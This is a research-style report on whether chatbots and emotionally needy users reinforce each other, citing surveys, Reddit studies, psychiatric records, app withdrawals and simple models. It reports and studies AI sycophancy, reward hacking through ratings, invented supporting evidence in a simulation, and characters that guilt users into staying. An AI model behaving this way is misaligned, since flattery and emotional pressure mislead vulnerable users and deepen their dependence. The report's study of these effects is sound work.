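# The feedback loop between users who seek emotional intensity and AI models that supply it, and how to detect it

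## What the loop is and what would prove it

Some people turn to AI chatbots for comfort, praise and affection, which the models tend to provide. A reinforcing loop would exist if affirmation led a user to seek more of it, and seeking more led the model to give more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI optimised for immediate appeal may create "self-reinforcing cycles of demand". Whether it does is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it seems.

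An invented case shows the parts of the loop. Ines, who lives alone, has a bad Sunday and tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The model replies that her anger makes sense and that her sister was unkind. She feels better and closes the app. Nine days later she returns with a smaller grievance and gets an equally warm reply. In the third week she adds a standing instruction to talk to her like a close friend, and the model starts opening its replies with an endearment and saying how proud it is of her. By the sixth week she opens the app most mornings before getting up and asks whether it missed her, and it says that it did.

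Demand is how much validation, affection or emotional stimulation a user seeks from a model, and supply is how much of it the model's replies contain. Ines's demand shows in her requests, her standing instruction and the shrinking gap between her visits; another user's might show in a choice of one model over another. The supply response is the change in supply caused by a change in demand, as when Ines asked for a friend and the replies grew more affectionate. The demand response is the change in later demand caused by what the model supplied, which occurred here if that affection is the reason Ines began to visit every morning. A reinforcing loop needs both responses to be positive. Ines's transcript shows her instruction and the endearments that followed, but not why she came back.

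Loops also differ in strength, or gain, which is the amount of further demand the model's response creates for each unit of added demand. Suppose a user starts sending ten more requests for comfort a week. With a gain of one half, the model's response to those ten leads to five more, its response to the five leads to two and a half, and the total increase settles at twenty. A user whose habits look settled may therefore still be in a weak loop. With a gain above one, each increase is larger than the last, and demand grows until something else limits it, such as boredom or the length of the day.

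### How common emotional use is

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend heavily on what a survey counts. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before a trial of different chatbots. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% used AI designed for companionship. Participants had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month, so they may have been more willing than most people to confide in one.

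Newer American figures are lower where the question is narrower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. About half of adults used no chatbot, so that tenth is roughly one chatbot user in five. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a figure of 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that using chatbots for emotional support is twice as common among adults under 30 as among adults overall.

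*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes a much larger share, 27% of American adult internet users, as "AI companion users", but its definition includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months. Of that 27%, 32% had discussed their feelings with a chatbot and 20% had turned to one when lonely. Those are about 9% and 5% of internet users, close to the Pew figures.

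Counts of conversations give even smaller shares. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts emotional support at roughly 3% of conversations with general-purpose models, while around 25% of people report using AI for it. One source of the 3% is Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which classed 2.9% of conversations as emotionally motivated and under 0.5% as companionship or roleplay. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a million conversations sampled in March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. That category includes questions about health, careers and money, and only 12% of those conversations concerned relationships, so the figure does not show that emotional use has doubled. The "Expressing" category in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*,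 at 11% of use, is broader still and covers personal reflection, exploration and play.

A third of people and a thirtieth of conversations are compatible figures, because the survey counts a person who had even one emotional conversation in a year, while the log also includes all of that person's other conversations. Both averages also hide a small group of heavy users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week (Platformer, *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*). A strong loop would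 put people in that group, but so would several other things.

### Emotional fusion

Emotional fusion is a state in which a user's mood and sense of worth depend on the model's responses. The term comes from family therapy. Murray Bowen, a psychiatrist who began developing a theory of the family as an emotional unit in the 1950s, held that people vary in "differentiation of self", roughly the ability to be close to others and keep one's own judgement. Fusion happens when that ability is weak. *Relationship between family functioning, differentiation of self and anxiety* (Dolz-del-Castellar, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) defines fusion with others as a tendency to seek union with significant others and to put their approval and acceptance above all else, and measures it with 14 of the 74 statements in its questionnaire. People with a poorly differentiated self may quickly adjust what they think,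 say and do to please others, according to The Bowen Center's *Differentiation of Self*.

Bowen's theory concerns relatives, and fusion is not a diagnosis for chatbot use. The theory also fits poorly with the idea of a loop. Bowen thought that a person's level of differentiation forms in childhood and adolescence and changes little afterwards without a long, deliberate effort. On that view, a user who relies on a model for approval already had that need and would have relied on somebody anyway. A reinforcing loop exists only if contact with the model increases the dependence.

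Studies measure parts of fusion. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, the sadness users felt each week when the conversations ended, and reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. Phang and colleagues used questionnaires on emotional dependence and problematic use. In the Elon University survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". That is weak evidence of dependence, since people can miss things they don't depend on. Researchers have paid less attention to sense of worth. Phang and colleagues used a classifier for expressions of self-doubt or worth, but such expressions don't show whether the model's replies raise or lower the user's self-esteem.

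Psychologists also distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but a person can keep seeking something that pleases them less and less. Because demand reflects wanting and a thumbs-up button mostly records liking, a fall in users' ratings does not prove that their demand is falling.

### Why a model might give more when a user asks for more

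Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the case warrants. A warm reply can call Ines's anger understandable without being sycophantic, but calling her sister unkind on Ines's account alone is sycophantic. Anthropic's 2026 analysis gives a similar example, in which a model agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships.

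Mirroring is a model's tendency to match the emotion in the user's message, so that a flat question gets a flat answer and a despairing one gets a reply full of concern. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, lists mirroring and validation among the recurring design features of companion products. Mirroring matters to a loop because it is itself a supply response. It also works downwards, so a user who calms down gets calmer replies. A model that flatters everybody to the same degree has a high supply but no supply response, because nothing the user does changes the amount.

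Preference training can strengthen both tendencies. People compare a model's replies, or a second model trained on human ratings scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model towards the preferred replies. Li and colleagues note that this can amplify supportive language and deference. Kirk and colleagues point out that the approval that shapes a model typically comes from brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people go on using the model for months. Phang and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where a model exploits social cues, such as flattery and mirroring, to raise its ratings. This can happen even if no developer wants dependent users, as long as people score affirming replies slightly higher on average.

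### Minutes, weeks and model generations

Both responses can occur within one conversation, over weeks of use, or from one model to the next. Evidence from one time scale is a poor guide to the others.

Within a conversation, the model generates each reply from everything that came before, so an affectionate turn becomes part of the input for the next reply. Anthropic's 2026 analysis found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, and in 9% of those where the user did not. This is consistent with the model supplying what users press for, but it is not conclusive, because users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, where sycophancy was already more common than average.

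Over weeks, demand shows in return visits and persistent settings; 28% of the companion users in the Elon University survey had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them. Demand may even fall within a conversation but rise over weeks, since a user who leaves each conversation comforted may want less by the end of the evening and still come back sooner the next day. In 2025 Anthropic found that users' messages typically became slightly more positive over the course of supportive conversations. It took the absence of clear negative spirals as reassuring, but noted that it had not studied emotional dependency.

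Across generations of models, one user's demand can shape what a new user receives, because the first user's approval goes into training a later model. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulated feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. This trend is consistent with a loop running through training, but it doesn't establish what caused the rise. Developers can also use training to counter the loop. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on relationship scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy and measured half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although other things had changed between the two models.

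### Four rival explanations

Ines's six weeks, with warmer replies alongside more frequent visits, would look much the same under at least four accounts that involve no loop.

She may simply have a stable taste for warmth. New users need time to learn what a chatbot can do and how to set it up, so even a person with a fixed taste can make more and more requests for a few weeks before leveling off. A loop with a gain below one also levels off, so the shape of the curve will not distinguish the two. Changing the replies will. If the model becomes less warm, a user with a fixed taste will still want as much warmth as before and may look for it elsewhere.

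Loneliness can produce the pattern across a whole population. If lonely people use chatbots more and ask them for more comfort, heavy users will report more dependence and less company in surveys, whether or not the chatbot changed anything. Phang and colleagues found that very high usage correlated with self-reported signs of dependence, which either a loop or prior loneliness would predict.

Or suppose that Ines's father fell ill in the third week. Her messages would express more distress and a mirroring model would return more concern, so demand and supply would rise together, then fall together once he recovered. The supply response would be real, but the illness, not the replies, would account for her demand.

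The closest evidence for a loop shows an effect in only one direction. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the listener at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even when they had wanted a human. But every AI listener had the same instruction to be supportive, and the experiment was not designed to test whether greater demand makes a model more supportive. If a chatbot is as warm as it can be from the first message, users may come to want it more, but their demand can't make it warmer, so there is no loop.

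These accounts do not exclude a loop. Loneliness might explain who starts confiding in a chatbot and a loop how far it goes.

### The tests a loop must pass

To show that a reinforcing loop exists, researchers have to show that both the supply response and the demand response are positive. The demand response could be negative, since comfort might satisfy the wish for comfort as food satisfies hunger. More supply would then lower later demand and damp the feedback. Both responses also have to hold for the same kind of user and model, on the same time scale, so a supply response in one product and a demand response in another are not enough.

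Supply must also rise before the demand it supposedly increases, and demand must rise before supply rises again. If dated records show that Ines's visits had already multiplied before the replies grew warmer, the warmer replies did not start the increase. The right order does not prove causation, however, because her father's illness might have caused both changes, affecting the replies on Monday and the number of her visits only on Thursday.

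That leaves intervention, which means changing one side of the loop and measuring how the other responds. To test the supply response, researchers can give a model the same problem in calmer and needier words and compare the replies. To test the demand response, they have to randomly assign people to warmer or cooler models and record what those people seek afterwards. They have to keep recording for some time, because a user who loses an affectionate model may protest and ask for more before losing interest. Random assignment controls for taste, loneliness and crises, because on average these are balanced across the groups.

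Kirk and colleagues measured a one-way effect. They fixed the level of relationship-seeking in each participant's model, using a technique that participants' instructions could not easily override. This gave a clean measure of how users' demand responds to the model, but largely prevented the model from responding to that demand. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to let the model adapt to some users and hold it fixed for others. Greater growth in demand among users whose model adapts would be evidence of the loop.

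## What users and clinicians report, including when a model is changed

Only Ines could explain why she opened the app every morning. Many real users have offered such explanations on Reddit, where people post publicly under pseudonyms, and several research teams have collected them. Psychiatric case notes add what clinicians have observed. Users also reveal what they want when a company suddenly takes it away, as Replika did in 2023 and OpenAI did in 2025.

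### Users who call themselves addicted

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. They searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence", kept the entries in which people described their own problems, and sorted them by the main kind of use. In 125 entries, users had become absorbed in stories they acted out with chatbot characters. In 86, they had grown attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner, and in 13 they could not stop asking it questions. The main kind of use was unclear in the other 110.

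Affirmation matters most among users with a chatbot friend or partner. Users blamed the chatbot's agreeableness in 13 entries, and one with low self-esteem described getting hooked on a "false sense of validation and love". Loneliness came up more often, in 23 entries. Roleplayers tended to point to customisation, the power to shape a character or scene as they liked (22 entries). Some people who feel addicted to a chatbot are therefore hooked on a story they control, and praise may matter little to them.

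Shen and colleagues trace all of these patterns to what they call the "AI Genie", the idea that users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. A model that provides whatever users ask for has a strong supply response, but it does not necessarily make them want more. They suggest that chatbots do have this effect, because time with the chatbot deepens emotional reliance and reliance leads to more time. They propose this cycle in their discussion but did not measure it, and it includes no step at which the model gives more.

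*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) examined 318 posts about Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Those who explained why they had started mostly described an existing need. Of their posts, 39 mentioned coping with stress or distress, 24 loneliness and 13 a search for mental health support, compared with 10 for creative expression and 8 for entertainment. In 18 posts, use fell after the writer made friends, began a relationship or found other priorities. One teenager saw no reason to roleplay with a bot after getting a boyfriend. These declines suggest that loneliness in users' lives outside the app was driving the demand, although a weak feedback loop could have amplified it in the meantime.

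Other accounts describe chatbots making emotional appeals when users are about to leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. One user reported that a character acted upset when told the user would be away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot was not real. In these cases the chatbot supplies more emotional intensity when the user's demand may fall, whereas in a reinforcing loop it supplies more when demand rises. These appeals could still keep demand high by making it harder to leave.

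### Whether users come to need more

Psychologists often describe behavioural addictions using six components set out by Mark Griffiths. The component closest to a reinforcing loop is tolerance, the need for more of an activity to get the same effect. If reassurance that once calmed a user for a week now calmed them for only a day, they would seek more of it even if the model's replies had not changed. Researchers looked for all six components in both the Character.AI study and the study of self-described addiction. For the Character.AI posts, the table gives the most common sub-category of each component, except tolerance, for which it gives both.

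| Component | Meaning | Teenagers on Character.AI (318 posts) | Self-described addiction (197 entries reporting symptoms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates thoughts and behaviour | 43 felt attached to bots | 109 |
| Conflict | Use clashes with other activities or with the user's own wishes | 60 felt frustrated about their use | 63 |
| Relapse | The user tries to stop and returns | 15 | 45 |
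| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | 22 were upset by updates | 38 |
| Mood modification | The user relies on the activity to change a mood | 13 | 28 |
| Tolerance | The user needs more for the same effect | 13 "started out innocent"; 5 increased their use | None in the usual sense |

Both studies contain little evidence of tolerance. The thirteen Character.AI posts under "started out innocent" describe use that began casually and became serious, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the old amount had stopped satisfying users. Only five posts fell under the narrower heading of needing more time or deeper engagement to stay satisfied, and the examples are weak. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, which is a lot but doesn't show a growing need. Another went from occasional to daily use when they started to "sink into depression", which resembles the illness of Ines's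 father more than it does a feedback loop.

Shen and colleagues noticed that people broadened their use of the chatbot more than they increased their hours. They opened more conversations at once, brought it a wider range of tasks and turned to it for different kinds of emotional support. The team argues that this may be another form of tolerance, much as gamers who want to stay satisfied may look for new rewards instead of playing longer. That is possible, but people also find more uses for a tool as they get to know it. The rarity of tolerance does not rule out a loop, because users may not notice a gradual change, and habit can increase demand even if the chatbot comforts them as well as ever.

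### Complaints about flattery

Users of general-purpose chatbots have different complaints. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a ChatGPT forum with 11 million members for 73 terms related to sycophancy, and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025. About 1.4% of this discussion linked sycophancy to addiction, including emotional dependence on ChatGPT's validation. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) reports the same figure from the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation. Both estimates come from counting words from a list in discussions already selected by keyword, so they do not measure the share of ChatGPT users who feel addicted.

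Many users in this forum found the praise irritating, and some wrote instructions to suppress it. For them, more flattery led to a request for less, which is a negative demand response. But users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation. The average demand response across all users could therefore be near zero even if a loop was operating in a minority. The forum posts do not show that a loop was operating, since these users' troubles could explain why they sought affirmation.

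Users can also misremember how a model behaved. One user recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as fawning, but OpenAI had withdrawn an update in late April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

### Psychiatric case notes and lawsuits

Clinicians see some people who would never post about their chatbot use. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two assessors read the notes and agreed that chatbot use may have been harmful for 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms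 or to feel less lonely.

Staff had not asked patients systematically about chatbots, so the count of 38 does not show how common harm is. Mentions of chatbots rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the rise in potentially harmful cases to greater awareness among staff. He says delusions worsen because chatbots tend to validate what users believe. This explanation concerns what chatbots supply. Validation could strengthen a delusion without making the patient want more validation, and the researchers did not set out to measure emotional dependence.

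*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a slower course. Many clinicians report that a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. These reports are evidence about the order of events, which matters for identifying a loop. But clinicians mostly see people who came to harm, and seldom see those who showed the same early signs and then lost interest.

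In lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI, parents allege that chatbots drew their teenage children into dependence before the children died by suicide. A legal complaint presents only the evidence one side chose to include.

### When a company withdraws the supply

An update can change what a model supplies to all its users at once, regardless of how lonely each user is. Replika, a companion app, made such a change in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted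 links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let users who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

OpenAI made a similar change in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. In their larger study, Namvarpour and colleagues report that one user compared the update to an unwanted breakup. After a backlash, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, but later retired it.

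*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a comparison of the two events by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The updates likely caused the reaction, because an unrelated surge in loneliness is unlikely to have begun on the same day. But the percentages are shares of posts, not users, and upset users have more reason to post after an update than contented ones.

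People also complain when any favourite product gets worse, so *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) tested whether users' reactions went beyond disappointment. Replika users were asked to imagine losing their companion, a pet, or another favourite such as an app, a car or a game character. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion. However, they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

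Users' grief and protest show that demand can be strong and very specific. In the larger study by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user wanted a character back with its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Another could have rebuilt a character on a different service but felt that it would not be the same companion. Nobody could have wanted these mannerisms before encountering them, so the supply shaped what users wanted. This does not show that the supply increased how much affection they wanted, because they may have wanted that much already.

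The gap between the two apps is just as ambiguous. Greater intimacy may have made Replika's users more attached, or people who wanted a romantic partner may have chosen Replika. The users also lost different things, and OpenAI had advertised its change in advance, while Replika made its change abruptly. De Freitas told Boles that the effects might reflect differences between people, such as some having fewer offline friends, but suspects that both these differences and the apps' design contribute.

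Users' behavior in the months after a withdrawal would reveal more than their first protests, because it would show whether they lose interest or look for the same warmth elsewhere. There are hints of both in the Character.AI posts. Some teenagers quit because new filters had made the bots too censored and boring (17 posts), while a few tried similar sites (six posts). Replika reversed its change after about seven weeks and OpenAI restored GPT-4o, which cut both withdrawals short. GPT-4o's later retirement allows a longer follow-up, although its former users can still turn to other warm models.

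In both reversals, users demanded their old companions back and the companies restored them. This is evidence of a supply response by the company, rather than by the model during a conversation. However, the companies only returned to what they had supplied before, and GPT-4o's retirement suggests that such pressure has limits.

### Attachment, addiction and loops

Words like "grief" and "withdrawal" suggest a diagnosis that the evidence may not support. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers concluded that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction. In classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress,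 feels secure enough with their support to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite harm. Shen and colleagues disagree about addiction, and regard the Reddit entries they studied as evidence of a distinct behavioural phenomenon.

The review's original search records had not survived, so the reviewers had to verify their sources again, and their set of 12 is not exhaustive. Despite these weaknesses, their caution is reasonable. The reactions to updates are good evidence of distress at separation, and many users clearly turn to chatbots when upset. There is less evidence that chatbots help people explore the world, though one teenager reported that practising with a chatbot gave them the confidence to approach a crush. Some users describe signs of addiction that go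 beyond heavy use, such as neglecting schoolwork and repeatedly failing to quit. No clinician assessed them, so their posts make it plausible that some people have a serious problem but don't establish a new disorder.

A reinforcing loop does not depend on either label. Smokers can be addicted to cigarettes even though cigarettes don't respond to them, and a weak loop could make a user want slightly more affirmation without harming them.

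### What self-selected accounts can establish

Namvarpour and colleagues searched the Character.AI forum for terms including "addict", "craving", "quit" and "I can't live without", so conflict and relapse were bound to be common in the results, and teenagers who used the app happily or drifted away from it were unlikely to appear. Such a sample cannot show how common dependence is, because a few hundred posts about dependence could come from a problem that affects one user in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

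The posts also lack a comparison group of similar people who received less affirmation. Their writers describe the beginning in hindsight, and someone who is now struggling may remember a smoother escalation than the one that took place. Researchers who have only the post cannot check whether the model's replies grew warmer before the user began visiting more often, though chat logs from users who reported harm can provide some of this information.

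Self-selected accounts can establish that some people keep returning to a chatbot against their own wishes, and that some feel bereaved when a company changes it. These accounts also suggest what to measure, since a study that recorded only hours of use would miss the broadening that Shen and colleagues describe and the guilt some teenagers feel about leaving.

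## Mathematical models and simulations of mutual reinforcement

People who call themselves addicted can describe a spiral, but their accounts give no way to work out how strong the two responses must be to produce one. Two equations are enough for that. They count time in weeks and put supply, S, and demand, D, on arbitrary scales:

S(t) = s0 + m·D(t)

D(t+1) = d0 + r·D(t) + k·S(t)

In the first equation, s0 is the warmth a chatbot shows a user who asks for none, and m is the supply response, the extra warmth it gives for each unit of demand. In the second equation, next week's demand depends on d0, the need that comes from the rest of the user's life; r, the share of this week's demand that carries over; and k, the demand response, which is the demand that each unit of supply creates.

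Suppose demand rises by one unit for a week. The chatbot supplies m more, which makes next week's demand higher by km. A share r of that increase survives into the following week, r² into the week after, and so on, so the whole increase adds up to km(1 + r + r² + …), or km/(1 − r). This is the loop gain. To find the level at which demand rests, set D(t+1) equal to D(t) and put the first equation into the second:

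D = (d0 + k·s0) / (1 − r − k·m)

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero exactly when the gain reaches one. Beyond that point demand has no resting level.

The table uses r = 0.6, k = 0.5, d0 = 0.5 and s0 = 1, and starts from the demand that an unresponsive chatbot would produce. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Supply response (m) | Loop gain | Demand after 4 weeks | Demand after 12 weeks | Resting level |
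|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.125 | 7.3 | 20.4 | None |

A loop can therefore quadruple demand and still level off. The increase can take months, and in the first weeks a loop that will level off looks much like one that will keep growing.

Even in this simple model, high demand alone does not show that there is a loop. At m = 0.6, the responsive chatbot ends up supplying 7 units a week. A chatbot that gave every user 7 units a week from the first day, whatever they asked for, would also bring demand to 10. The two differ in how demand responds to a disturbance. If her father's illness raises Ines's demand by one unit for a week, 13% of the rise remains four weeks later with the fixed chatbot and 66% with the responsive one. If she becomes permanently lonelier, and d0 goes from 0.5 to 1, her demand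 eventually rises by 1.25 with the fixed chatbot and by 5 with the responsive one.

### Habituation and other limits

Habituation, the fading of a response to something repeated, can damp the loop, but only if it makes warm replies raise later demand less. For example, if familiarity halves k from 0.5 to 0.25, the gain at m = 0.9 falls from 1.125 to 0.56, and demand settles at 4.3 instead of growing. Participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found warm AI less engaging over time, but fading enjoyment could also lead to tolerance, which would strengthen the loop.

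A chatbot's warmth also has a limit. If supply in the m = 0.9 case cannot exceed 10 units, demand stops rising at 13.75. An observer at that stage would see a heavy user whose demand was steady and a chatbot that no longer responded to changes in that demand.

### Why supply might raise demand

The equations take k as given. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could make k positive, each with different consequences for a user whose life improves.

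*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews a theory of drug addiction that Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993. According to the theory, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-react to drugs and the cues associated with them, but only in vulnerable people, and the effect can last for years. Because dopamine drives wanting and not pleasure, the person comes to want the drug more without liking it more. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions stopped seeking food, yet still made facial expressions of enjoyment when given sugar solution. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported a growing desire for alcohol, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

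In the two-equation model, sensitisation would make k grow with exposure, the opposite of habituation. It would also give cues a role, so that just waking up beside her phone could prompt Ines to open the app. But the theory was developed to explain drug addiction. Robinson and Berridge now extend it to some behavioural addictions, based on evidence from binge eating, gambling and compulsive sexual behaviour. They also report that uncertainty strengthens wanting. For example, rats are more attracted to a cue that brings food half the time than to one that always does. A chatbot that reliably comforts people lacks the uncertainty of a slot machine.

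The model magnifies differences between users, which is why the theory's emphasis on vulnerable people matters. With m = 0.6, users whose k is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 settle at demands of 5.6, 10 and 27.5. Modest differences in susceptibility could therefore produce the small group of very heavy users found in usage data, but so could large differences in loneliness.

A rival explanation is negative reinforcement, in which people repeat an action because it removes something unpleasant. If a chatbot eases Ines's loneliness, she may learn to open it whenever she is lonely, even though she is no lonelier than before. If being without the chatbot itself becomes distressing, the chatbot has added to the need it relieves. Robinson and Berridge accept that many addicted people take drugs to escape distress, but doubt that this is the main cause of addiction, because people relapse months after withdrawal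 has ended and sometimes when they are not distressed.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when a user's life gets better. If the user was seeking relief from loneliness, demand should fall, as it did for the teenagers who left Character.AI after making friends, whereas if the user's wanting has become sensitised, the old cues should keep prompting visits.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader argument for a positive k. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want, usually assumes that those wants are stable and formed before the person meets the AI. The essay argues that a lasting relationship with an AI changes both what a user wants and how the user judges the replies, so alignment has a "non-stationary target". Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system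 while taking this mutual influence into account. A standard example of a badly specified goal is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. The emotional counterpart would be a chatbot that earns approval by comforting people and leaves them needing more comfort.

The essay also describes a slower route. Poor human relationships often come before strong attachment to AI, and easy company from a chatbot might make people less able to handle compromise and conflict with others. Their human relationships would then get worse, which would increase their need for the chatbot. None of this determines the size of k, or even its sign. A relationship that shapes preferences could also lead a user to want less reassurance, and the essay considers AI that supports people's long-term growth even when this causes some discomfort.

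### How a flatterer misleads an ideal reasoner

The most detailed models of mutual reinforcement concern beliefs rather than feelings. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule, which means that she changes her mind exactly as much as she thinks each piece of evidence warrants. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts undecided. In the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

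1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. With a probability called π it is sycophantic, and gives whichever report, true or invented, best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
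4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies her odds for the conclusion it supports by 1.5. If she receives twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she goes from even odds to more than 99% certainty that vaccines are dangerous, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic. The chatbot never aims to persuade her of this, but as she becomes more convinced of the danger, she voices that opinion more often and so receives more support for it.

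The settings also imply a tipping point, much like a gain of one. Once the user is nearly sure of the falsehood, each sycophantic reply moves her a full step further from the truth, while an honest reply moves her back by a fifth of a step on average. If more than one reply in six is sycophantic, she tends to become more confident in the falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π). Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 they occurred in half of the conversations, because the replies carried no information about the world and the user became convinced of whatever she happened to say first.

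For comparison, they replaced the flatterer with a chatbot that made random claims just as often, regardless of what the user had said. This isolates the effect of the feedback. The random chatbot produced fewer spirals at every level above zero.

Two remedies reduced spiralling but did not eliminate it. A sycophantic chatbot restricted to true statements caused fewer spirals, but could still mislead by choosing which truths to mention. A user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her, and estimated how often it did so, spiralled much less often. She still spiralled more than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of flattery, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was obvious enough for her to discount it. Selected truths misled this wary user more often than inventions did, probably because they are harder to detect.

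Flattery can do damage without changing people's opinions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proposes a model in which the chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis instead of from the world. Averaged over many users, the probability of each hypothesis stays the same, but each user becomes more confident in the one she started with.

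Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was only that all the numbers were even. Of those whose chatbot showed them random even sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour. The default chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as one given openly sycophantic instructions. A three-round number puzzle is very different from a quarrel with a sister, but the result suggests that affirmation might make Ines surer of her grievance without making her want more affirmation, a possibility the two-equation model leaves out.

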